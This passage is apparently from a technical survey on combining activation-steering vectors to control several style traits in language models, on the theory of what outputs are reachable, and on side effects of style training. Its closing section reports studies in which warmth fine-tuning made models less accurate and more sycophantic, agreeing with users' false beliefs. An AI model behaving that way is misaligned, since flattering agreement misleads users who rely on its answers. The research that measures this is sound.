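van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tested whether sums work in practice. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and five attitudes: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, sycophancy and opposition to immigration. The model answered questions with two options, such as whether to take a small chance of money today or a larger one next month. The researchers combined the five vectors in eight ways, by adding or averaging them, with or without individually tuned strengths, and in the positive or negative direction.

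The paper calls the results "largely unsuccessful". Only short-sightedness moved substantially in the intended direction, and not in every version. The combined vector generally moved opposition to immigration in the wrong direction. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. The test measured attitudes in single-word answers, so it is only indirect evidence about style in longer texts.

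### Adding each vector at its own layer

van der Weij and colleagues had more success when they added the five vectors at five successive layers, from 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they had to separate steering. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy did not respond, but its vector had not worked alone either.

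In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues developed this idea by finding the best layer and strength for each vector alone, then using those settings together. They conclude that simply adding vectors can work with this method. One of their tests combined a change of language with conciseness on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

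The score combined whether the answer was in the requested language, how much shorter it was than a baseline answer, and whether it was relevant and coherent. For this pair, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for a brief answer in the language, and steering's scores varied more between languages.

A response can score well in the paper even if it is ungrammatical and incomplete. In one example listed as a success, Llama-3.1-8B was asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. It produced a single line of ungrammatical German about vaccines preventing infection, illness and pain, with no mention of herd immunity. The length score also improves with any reduction, so it measures whether the text gets shorter, not whether it reaches a given length.

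The language and conciseness vectors were nearly at right angles in most layers, with a slight positive cosine in the late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the weaker results, but this is uncertain because they added both vectors well before the late layers. The overlap was greater for languages that need more tokens to express the same content, so the vectors may partly reflect the length of the text.

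Subbiah and colleagues used ordinary questions to compare several ways of combining two vectors. The "right angles" method removes the part of the second vector that points along the first. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how strongly it showed each trait.

| Method | Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence | Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors made to be at right angles | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
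| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average with tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

With every method, the traits were much weaker than under separate steering, by 16 to 40 points. Adding the vectors at different layers often produced incoherent text. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but Subbiah and colleagues used a different method. They considered only layers 16 and 20, and when both traits worked best at the same layer, they moved one vector down one layer. They also kept both vectors at full strength, whereas averaging halves each one. Some of the incoherence may therefore come from the total size of the change to the activations rather than the choice of layers.

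The size of the push probably also explains why the text became more coherent as the researchers averaged equal-length vectors for more traits. The average of $n$ vectors at right angles is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as each vector, so with four traits and the same strength setting, the total push is half that for one trait. But the traits faded, and with four at once, most methods produced text that on average showed none of the requested preferences or even went against them.

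The timing of steering may matter as well as the layer. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. They found that these models settle a text's topic and sentiment at different times, and that constant steering does more damage when it targets several attributes.

### Setting a value instead of pushing

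Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and colleagues instead move each activation to a chosen position along the vector. If $u$ has length 1 and $t$ is the chosen position, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (t - u\cdot h)\,u.$$

An activation that is already at $t$ does not move. But the order matters when two vectors overlap. If their cosine is 0.87, setting the second trait also moves the activation along the first vector by 0.87 times the distance it moves along the second, which partly undoes the first setting.

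To remove this dependence on order, the researchers write the relevant part of the activation as $z_1u_1 + z_2u_2$ and set $z_1$ and $z_2$ together. They call this orthogonalisation, but it does not make the traits fully independent, because the position along $u_1$ is $z_1 + cz_2$, which still changes with $z_2$. Choosing $z_1$ and $z_2$ to give the desired positions along both vectors would avoid this, but might require large changes to the activation when the vectors are closely aligned.

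The tests of the method used Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as the strength of another changed. For pairs of traits whose vectors had a cosine of at least 0.62, the average variation was 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the new method. When one trait was set after the other, the variation was 0.98 for the first and 0.36 for the second, as expected from the arithmetic.

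Most of the improvement seems to come from setting values rather than from changing coordinates. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were already almost at right angles, yet the new method reduced variation just as much in relative terms, from 0.57 to 0.22 for one trait and from 0.32 to 0.10 for the other.

Some interference remained. For example, a user might want a warm model that isn't sycophantic. A vector that reduced sycophancy from 85.0% to 46.0% of answers also reduced warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector in the ordinary way raised warmth only to 30.0%, while the new method raised it to 43.0%, still below its original level. Sycophancy was 51.5% in both cases.

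### K-Steering

Two of the researchers behind that method had earlier tried to avoid adding vectors altogether. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, which uses one classifier for all the attributes:

1. **Collect activations.** The model writes answers in each style, and a program records the activation at the last position of each answer.
2. **Train a classifier.** A small network with two hidden layers learns to identify the style from that activation. It produces a score for every style.
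3. **Define a loss.** While the model is writing, the program gives the current activations to the classifier. The loss is low when the wanted styles have high scores and the unwanted ones have low scores.
4. **Take a step.** The program calculates which change in the activations would reduce the loss fastest and moves them in that direction.

If $T^+$ is the set of wanted styles, $T^-$ the set to avoid and $f_k$ the classifier's score for style $k$, the loss and the update are

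$$L(h) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{k\in T^+} f_k(h) + \operatorname*{mean}_{k\in T^-} f_k(h), \qquad h' = h - \alpha\nabla L(h).$$

If each score were just a weighted sum of the activations, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would amount to adding one fixed vector. Hidden layers let the direction change with the activation, so the best way to make a text more casual may depend on how empathetic it already is. The program can also take several small steps and recalculate the direction each time.

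Oozeer and colleagues compared a single K-Steering step with averaged steering vectors on two datasets of their own. ToneBank contains questions that a model can answer in several conversational tones, and DebateMix covers ten styles of argument. Their main measure came from a separate classifier applied to the steered model's final-layer activations. The table shows how much the probability of the requested tones rose on ToneBank, with averaged vectors first and K-Steering second.

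| Tones requested | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| Two | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| Three | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in eight of the nine cases, although the paper's text says all nine. Both methods had little effect with three tones. Neither method was clearly better when the researchers applied them at every layer and had an LLM judge score debate styles.

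### ORBIT

Ghasemi and colleagues returned to fixed directions in June 2026. Their method, ORBIT, rotates activations instead of pushing them. It works in five steps:

1. **Describe each trait.** A program computes the usual steering vector for each trait, plus a second direction that captures the largest remaining differences between the contrasting examples.
2. **Build a shared subspace.** It combines these directions into one set of axes at right angles to one another, so that overlapping directions do not count twice.
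3. **Check each token.** It measures how far the current activation points along each trait vector. If the value is positive, the trait's gate is zero. If the value is negative, the gate equals its size.
4. **Choose a direction.** It weights the trait vectors by their gates and adds them, so the traits the activation most opposes count most.
5. **Rotate.** It turns the part of the activation inside the shared subspace to point in that direction, keeps its length the same, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

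Suppose humour and empathy have vectors at right angles, ignoring the second direction for each trait, and a token's activation is at −3 on humour and −4 on empathy. The gates are 3 and 4, so the combined direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's length within the subspace is 5, so rotating it to the combined direction gives 3 for humour and 4 for empathy. Both traits now have the right sign, and the length is still 5.

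The rotation can remove a trait that is already present. If the activation starts at (−3, 4), only the humour gate is open. The printed algorithm then rotates the activation to (5, 0), which adds humour but removes the empathy. According to the paper's overview, the program may use a smaller subspace when only one trait needs correction, which would give (3, 4) here and keep the empathy.

Because rotation preserves an activation's length, ORBIT can act at every layer without the pushes building up. Rotation has little effect when an activation contains almost nothing in the shared subspace, so the researchers also add a small push, whose strength they tune for each combination of traits. ORBIT is meant to express every requested trait, but it has no setting for how humorous or empathetic a text should be.

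The table gives the geometric gains for conversational tones. A gain is positive only when every requested tone improves. Each cell lists the gains for summed vectors, K-Steering and ORBIT, in that order.

| Tones requested | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +2.52 / +1.24 / +2.76 | +3.31 / 0.00 / +3.30 | +2.54 / +0.53 / +2.94 |
| Two | +0.44 / −0.12 / +0.81 | +1.18 / 0.00 / +1.42 | +0.26 / −0.03 / +0.92 |
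| Three | −0.13 / −0.06 / +0.02 | −0.02 / 0.00 / +0.59 | −0.07 / −1.01 / +0.24 |

ORBIT's advantage over summed vectors is clearest with two tones. With three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, its gain is only +0.02. The judge's average rating still rose from 5.22 to 5.79 out of 10, but the tone that did worst fell by 0.99 points on average. A positive average gain can include many answers in which at least one tone got worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues are wrong in this case to take the positive gains to mean that all the requested tones improved together.

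ORBIT did better with personality traits such as humour, empathy and deception. On Llama-3.2-3B, its gains were 4.36 for one trait, 2.32 for two and 0.99 for three. The unsteered model showed little of these traits, which left more room for improvement.

The exact gains should be treated with caution because one reported gain does not match the ratings. For a single tone, geometric gain is the change in the rating. ORBIT raised the rating from 3.80 to 6.11 on Llama-3.2-3B, a change of 2.31, but the paper reports a gain of 2.76. Leaving out answers whose rating did not change could produce such a gap.

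The ratings also seem to depend on how many tones the judge scores at once. The researchers tested every combination of the five tones, so each tone has equal weight in the average whether requests name one, two or three. The unsteered model's average should therefore stay about the same, but it rises from 3.80 for one tone to 5.06 for two and 5.22 for three. Comparing methods on the same request is safer than comparing requests that name different numbers of tones.

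Geometry still limits ORBIT. For the opposed tones "concise" and "expert", it raised the concise rating only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert rating from 7.50 to 7.69. It did far better at making text more casual and less expert, raising the casual rating from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowering the expert rating from 7.31 to 1.41, though coherence dropped from 94.7 to 84.4 out of 100. Those two changes probably reinforce each other, since casual writing usually sounds less expert.

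### Why the evaluations disagree

Oozeer and colleagues found that K-Steering usually beats combined steering vectors. In Ghasemi and colleagues' tests, however, summed vectors got higher ratings than K-Steering in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. Both groups used ToneBank and Llama-3.2-3B, but their tests differed in almost every other way.

| | K-Steering paper | ORBIT paper |
|---|---|---|
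| Main measure | A classifier reading the final layer's activations | An LLM judge rating the text |
| Examples for ordinary vectors | Each tone against other tones | Each tone against its opposite |
| Training of K-Steering's classifier | 256 units per hidden layer, 30 passes through the data | 128 units, 5 passes |
| Range of strengths | Typically 0.1 to 1,024 | 1 to 32 |

The first difference favours K-Steering in its developers' tests, because the method changes activations to get the desired output from one classifier, and another classifier of the same design then scores the result. The classifiers read different layers and learned from different examples, but they may still respond to the same patterns, including some that hardly affect the text. Bing and Shao's tests of classifier inversion showed an extreme version of this problem.

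Oozeer and colleagues checked their results with an LLM judge on the 15 combinations where the methods differed most. The judge's verdict matched the classifier's on 10. For requests with three attributes, it matched on only two of five, and the judge ranked averaged vectors higher on the others. The evidence for K-Steering is therefore weakest for the larger combinations it was meant to handle.

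The ORBIT tests probably understate how well K-Steering works, at least on Qwen2.5-7B. Both groups looked for the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. On Qwen, K-Steering barely changed the tone ratings or the coherence, which suggests that the ORBIT search stopped at its upper limit of 32 before the method had much effect. Kang and colleagues needed strengths about ten times as large for their Qwen models as for their Llama models, so a limit that suits Llama could easily be too low for Qwen.

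This doesn't explain the results on Llama-3.2-3B, where K-Steering with one tone lowered coherence from 90.4 to 83.6. The push was large enough to damage the text, but the tone rating reached only 4.59, compared with 5.75 for ordinary vectors. The smaller classifier and shorter training may have contributed. The choice of contrasting examples could also matter, because comparing an expert answer with a novice's should give a clearer direction than comparing it with a mixture of other tones.

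The ORBIT paper's measure is more relevant to the quality of the finished text. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ranked ORBIT first, summed vectors second and K-Steering third for two and three personality traits on Qwen. But it scored the same outputs, so it could not correct for poor tuning of a competing method.

### Learned gates, subspaces and tokens

Other methods learn from examples how to combine attributes. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) introduces MAT-STEER, which learns a vector and a gate for each attribute. The gate sets the vector's strength at each token. Training favours vectors at right angles to each other and gates that stay mostly closed, so that two attributes rarely act on the same token in conflicting ways. In the paper's tests, using the gates to select tokens worked better than steering every token or a random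 selection. As the number of attributes rose from one to four, MAT-STEER's lead over ordinary fine-tuning grew by 5.65 percentage points.

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) presents MSRS, a method that learns one set of directions shared across attributes and a separate set for each attribute. Related attributes can therefore have some directions in common without having to share all of them.

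Ghasemi and colleagues, who developed ORBIT, compared it with two learned methods, MSRS and MAT-STEER, on Llama 3 8B, aiming for answers that were more helpful, more coherent and less wordy. On a scale from 0 to 4, wordiness fell from 2.71 to 2.50 with ORBIT, stayed at 2.71 with MSRS and rose to 2.89 with MAT-STEER. Both learned methods also made the answers slightly less helpful and less coherent. MAT-STEER was trained on ordinary rated answers, while ORBIT used pairs of opposing prompts, so the training material may account for some of the difference.

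Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to compare their method with MAT-STEER but could not reproduce its data split. Their unsteered model scored 89.0% on a test of toxic language, while the one in the MAT-STEER paper scored 48.1%, so the improvements from steering aren't comparable.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) steers the model through its input instead of its activations. The method trains a new token for each behaviour, using behaviours that a program can check. It then freezes those tokens and trains one more that means "and", which is placed between two behaviour tokens to request both. The paper reports that the "and" token also works with behaviours and combinations absent from its training, although Ghasemi and colleagues describe the method as needing new training for each combination. For larger models, training on pairs was enough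 to handle bigger combinations.

### Comparison with prompting

The prompts used to generate examples for a steering vector already make the model write in the desired style, so any steering method should have to outperform prompting. Neither the K-Steering paper nor the ORBIT paper includes prompting in its main comparisons.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with methods that steer activations, testing 500 concepts one at a time on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge rated whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and ordinary steering vectors averaged 0.239. The best activation method, which learns its vector by training on example answers, reached 0.543. With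 every activation method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

Many of the concepts were subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A prompt can easily get a model to mention such a subject, while a vector may force it into unrelated answers. The gap between prompting and steering could be smaller for tone or formality. Prompting also improved much more with model size than steering did. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores for ordinary vectors hardly changed.

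Later, in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features. By selecting features better, they brought steering close to AxBench's score for fine-tuning with a small adapter. That score was 0.615, still well below the score for prompting.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. When the steering acted on all layers, its best version beat prompting on a set of character traits for all three models tested, but it did not consistently beat prompting on other tasks.

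There is less evidence on combinations of features, and it is mixed. In September 2026, prompting generally worked better than separate vectors for language and conciseness. However, steering tokens worked better than written instructions, and using both worked better still.

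## Which combinations of features a model can reach

Every method described so far misses some of its targets. A miss alone doesn't show whether a better prompt or more training would have helped, because the request may have been impossible. Requests can fail for four main reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Four reasons why a request fails

Some combinations of features are impossible by definition. A 100-word text can't have 120 distinct words, and a three-word sentence can't average 3.5 letters per word, because that would take 10.5 letters. Such cases can be identified by calculation, without running a model. Nguyen and colleagues' program used rules of this kind to reject impossible targets.

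Other requests are arithmetically possible, but no good text on the topic meets them. Suppose a pharmacist wants a ten-word label that names the drug hydroxychloroquine and reads at grade 3. Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which gives the school grade as

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

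The drug's name has six syllables and the other nine words have at least one each, so the label has at least 15. As a single sentence, it scores 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about grade 6. Reaching grade 3 takes at least five sentences averaging two words each, which is possible but would make a poor label.

One good text that meets the target, whether written by a person or a model, rules out this explanation. Proving that no such text exists is much harder, because a search may have missed it and people disagree about what counts as good. Chang and colleagues assume that a writer can vary the dimensions they use independently. That is reasonable in general, but it doesn't show that every source text has a good rewrite at every target.

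A third possibility is that good texts exist but the model almost never writes one. Llama-3.1-8B's stiff rewrite of "i know x from high school" is probably an example, since the same model wrote a formal, readable version after further training. Best-of-N sampling can test for this, but finding no good text is weak evidence that the model can't write one. If none of 128 independent attempts succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

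Finally, the user may not find a prompt that works. For the easiest texts, Zhou and colleagues' system asked for 420 words to get 300. A user who simply asked for 300 would have got a text that was too short, even though the model could write the right length. To detect this problem, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and vary the prompt, because a low success rate under a single prompt could come from a poor prompt or from a model that rarely writes such texts under any prompt.

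### Low probability is not impossibility

The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so with unrestricted sampling a language model can in principle write any text. The probability of a given text may be negligible, though. For example, a particular text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. A useful theory must therefore cover whether a prompt can make the wanted text likely.

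Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) approached this question in *Taming AI Bots* with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft. They treat the text so far as the state of the system and the user's prompts as the control inputs. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model almost certain to produce it. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. A model counts as well trained if every sentence it produces with a probability above some threshold is meaningful.

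Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, but this depends on a strong assumption. They treat the model as a function from one meaning to another and postulate that this function is "effectively a bijection", which pairs each output meaning with exactly one input meaning. The postulate assumes that every meaning has an input that produces it, which is much of what a user would want them to prove. They call it the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that nobody can test it at the necessary scale today.

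They also prove that control over the last few tokens is possible if each possible next token results from exactly one choice of a particular earlier token, whatever the rest of the text. This condition is very demanding, because in practice changing one word in a prompt often leaves the most likely next word unchanged.

Even if the conclusion holds, it may not extend to style. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a group of sentences that a chosen classifier treats as equivalent. A formal sentence and its casual paraphrase can belong to the same group, in which case control over meanings wouldn't let a user choose between them.

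In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) argue that restricting the theory to meaningful sentences makes it hard to apply in practice, and they allow any sequence of tokens as a prompt. Their reachable set for a given starting text contains every output that some prompt can elicit when the model always picks its most likely next token.

An automatic search looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely next one for Falcon-7B, Llama-7B or Falcon-40B. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time. When the target was among the 75 tokens the model had originally ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

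An output that is unlikely under an ordinary prompt may therefore still be reachable with a different one. But the search could return nonsensical prompts, which a person might never think of. Control over one token is also weak evidence of control over the style of a whole text.

### Reachable and controllable sets

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measure whole responses instead. Their toolkit, which Apple released in January 2026, makes no assumptions about how the model works and needs only a range of permitted inputs, a measuring function and a way to draw starting prompts.

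Let $x_0$ be the starting prompt and $U$ the set of permitted inputs. After $t$ turns of conversation, the measuring function gives the latest response a value $y_t$. The *reachable set* contains every value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce:

$$R(x_0, U, t) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in U \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}$$

A value is *controllable* if the model can reach it from every starting prompt. A single starting prompt could therefore rule out a value, so Cheng and colleagues also define the $\alpha$-controllable set, which contains the values that the model can reach from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts. For example, if a model can reach a formality of 0.8 from nine out of ten starting prompts, that value belongs to the set for $\alpha = 0.1$ but not for $\alpha = 0.05$.

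Both sets depend on which inputs are permitted. Allowing longer prompts, worked examples or steering vectors can make new values reachable without changing the model's weights. A claim that a model can't write formal but simple text is therefore incomplete without a list of the inputs allowed.

A language model may also never produce a text with a formality of exactly 0.3333, because texts are discrete and there are gaps between their scores. The toolkit therefore divides a continuous scale into bins and accepts values within a chosen tolerance.

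### How many samples the guarantee needs

Nobody can try every input, so the toolkit draws inputs at random and records the values of the responses. The number of samples it needs follows from a short argument. Suppose a bin receives at least a fraction $p$ of the outputs. One sample misses it with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing at least one bin of this kind is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this chance below $\delta$ requires

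$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The theorem also requires at least as many samples as bins.

Take one starting prompt and one style dimension with 10 bins. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the test ignores bins that receive less than 5% of the outputs, the formula gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/10)}{\ln(0.95)} \approx 103.3,$$

so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this case with Gemma3-4B and formality. They used 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution and then ran the estimate 200 times. About 40 samples were enough in practice, so the bound was cautious by a factor of about 2.5.

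Three dimensions with 10 bins each give 1,000 combinations. A threshold of 5% would then be useless, since at most 20 bins could meet it. In the one-dimensional example, the threshold was half the share each bin would get if the outputs were spread evenly. The equivalent for 1,000 bins is 0.05%, for which the formula requires about 19,800 samples. A fourth dimension with 10 bins raises the requirement to about 244,000 samples.

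Cheng and colleagues point out that fewer samples are needed when dimensions are correlated. If longer texts are always more formal, for example, the outputs fill only a narrow band of the possible combinations. Three dimensions that vary together as if they were two might fill about 100 bins. With the threshold again at half an even share, the number of samples needed falls to about 1,500.

The drawback of this saving is that the nearly empty bins contain the unusual combinations, such as formal text that is easy to read, which are often the ones that researchers on joint control want to study. Cheng and colleagues suggest using fewer and larger regions when the full grid would need too many samples. For style, a researcher could test whether outputs fall inside or outside one target region. But with the threshold still at 0.05%, that takes about 7,400 samples, because finding rare outputs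 requires many samples however few bins there are.

If a target is missing from the estimated set, the proof by Cheng and colleagues shows only that the chosen inputs produce the missing values less often than the threshold. The target could be impossible, the model could produce it rarely, or a prompt outside the tested range could produce it easily. The proof therefore doesn't support their claim that such a target is unreachable with at least 95% confidence.

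One of the paper's examples also understates the number of samples needed. It tests whether prompts can keep a toxicity score between 0 and 0.4, using 8 bins and a threshold of 0.1%. The paper calls for 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The paper's calculation appears to mix base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 samples, the theorem guarantees only about 12% confidence.

To estimate the controllable set, the toolkit repeats the process from many starting prompts and keeps only the values reached from all of them. If the model fails to reach a value from at least 10% of starting prompts, the probability that the toolkit keeps that value after testing $k$ random prompts is at most $0.9^k$, or about 0.2% for 60 prompts. With the settings in the published experiments, the formulas give about 60 starting prompts and 200 conversations from each, for a total of more than 12,000 conversations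 for one dimension.

### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, three small models from 2025. Another model wrote the opening of each conversation. The user then asked for a story with a formality drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a trained classifier scored the answer. If the score did not match the requested value, the user gave both values in the next message and said whether the answer was too formal or too informal. Conversations could last up to five turns.

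Without examples in the prompt, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B all tended to write too formally, and none could reach the whole range of formality. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) reports that Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range after five turns. When the first request included five sentences labelled with their formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

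The researchers had checked by hand that suitable prompts existed for stories at both ends of the scale, so the extreme targets weren't impossible. The improvement with examples shows that the original prompt limited Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The cause is unclear for SmolLM3-3B. A better prompt might work, or the model might rarely write at some levels whatever the prompt.

Feedback did not always help more than examples. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. The models also often overshot the target. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%, and the first answer scored 99.72%. The next three answers told someone to proceed to "the designated location" at once, immediately or without delay, and all scored above 99.6%.

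A model can reach full coverage with only five evenly spaced outputs, because each output counts as reaching every value within 0.1 of its score. The example sentences had labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If the classifier agrees with those labels, a model could cover 80% of the range by copying the examples. If it always copied the example closest to the target, its average error would be only 0.06, compared with a median error of 0.09 for Qwen3-4B. In three sample conversations, Qwen3-4B took the closest example and changed a few words.

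Coverage also doesn't measure *calibration*, which is how closely the output matches the request. A model that reversed every request, writing at 0.9 when asked for 0.1 and at 0.1 when asked for 0.9, would cover the whole range but get almost every request wrong. A user who knew about the reversal could correct for it, but no such correction would work if the model responded haphazardly. Two image generators tested in the same paper, FLUX-s and SDXL, are an extreme case. They covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1.

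Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but calibration remained poor without examples. The 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. (The paper's text says this test allowed five turns, while a caption says one.) Cheng and colleagues compare this with an error of one third for random formality levels, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25. The Qwen model did no better than that on average, although it did respond to the request to some extent.

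Results on one feature didn't predict results on another. Qwen3-4B had covered the full range of formality, but when the researchers asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, again with five examples in the prompt, it covered only 7% of the range. SmolLM3-3B covered 18% and Gemma3-4B covered 61%. Qwen3-4B often wrote stock sentences instead, such as the one about the quick brown fox.

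Some of these failures may be due to the task itself. Models did worst at the longer word lengths, and few natural English sentences average ten letters per word. The prompt also gave "Stop redistribution!" as an example of a ten-letter average, but it averages nine.

All these experiments control one feature at a time. The theory allows several, and Amo Alonso and Pavone name guarantees for correlated features as a next step. Without tests that control both features at once, showing that a model can reach every level of formality and every length would not show that it can reach every combination of the two.

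### What a model can produce and what users can get

The toolkit chooses inputs automatically, whereas people have to find their own words. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the limits of the model from the difficulty of using it. Let $r$ be a score for how well a text suits a user, $r_X^*$ the best score of any possible text, and $r_S^*$ the best score among texts the model can produce. If the user ends up with a text that scores $r_h$, the total shortfall is

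$$r_X^* - r_h = (r_X^* - r_S^*) + (r_S^* - r_h).$$

The difference in the first brackets is the *producibility gap*, which no prompt can close. The difference in the second is the *steerability gap*, the value a user loses by not getting the best text the model can produce.

Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap alone by giving people a goal the model had already produced. They had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone, then asked participants to get the same model to reproduce the result. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts. Their prompts could use words from the original headline but not words that appeared only in the rewritten one.

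The study used 118 goal headlines and five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Other people rated how satisfied they would be with the results, and said they would be very satisfied only about 17% of the time. Further attempts didn't help on average. Raters judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, which is not statistically different from chance.

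The ban on words from the goal made the task harder than most real requests, where users can write whatever they like. Random sampling may also explain some of the misses, since even the original prompt might produce a different headline the second time. But the test was easier than joint control of style in one way, because the goals came from the model's own output and so would seldom have included combinations that it rarely writes.

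In a larger study of ten image generators, raters found 60% of the attempted reproductions unsatisfactory. In 54% of cases, they thought the user's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made. Many users had therefore described what they wanted fairly well, but the model had not followed the description.

The image study also tested whether people learned from their failed attempts. The researchers had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the images. When the model had as many attempts as the users, the best image from its rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87%. Much of the apparent progress could therefore have come from trying several prompts and getting a good image by chance.

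Restricting what a model can produce makes it easier to steer. A model that always wrote the same text would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best text it could produce. When Vafa and colleagues limited an image generator's random variation, users came closer to their goals, but the model could produce fewer of the images that people might want. A high steerability score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the range of outputs the model can produce.

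Changing how people express their wishes can help without restricting the model in this way. In another experiment, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, users wrote one prompt and then chose from suggested variations of the image instead of rewriting the prompt. When the suggestions were trained to be useful to simulated users, similarity to the goal improved on average more than twice as much as it did with rewritten prompts.

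## How changing style changes other behaviour

Users who ask for a warmer or shorter answer presumably expect the wording to change but not the claims. Researchers have tested that expectation mainly for warmth and brevity.

### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to give warmer answers. For training data, they took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer tone without changing its content. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on four sets of questions.

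| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

A regression across all models and tests puts the average rise at 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably refers to particular models or to harder versions of the questions.

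Those harder versions added a personal remark to each question. On questions with no belief or emotion attached, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The researchers also added false beliefs, for example by following a question about the capital of France with "I think the answer is London." The gap was then 11 points. Warmth training therefore made the models more sycophantic, but most of the gap was present even when the user gave no opinion.

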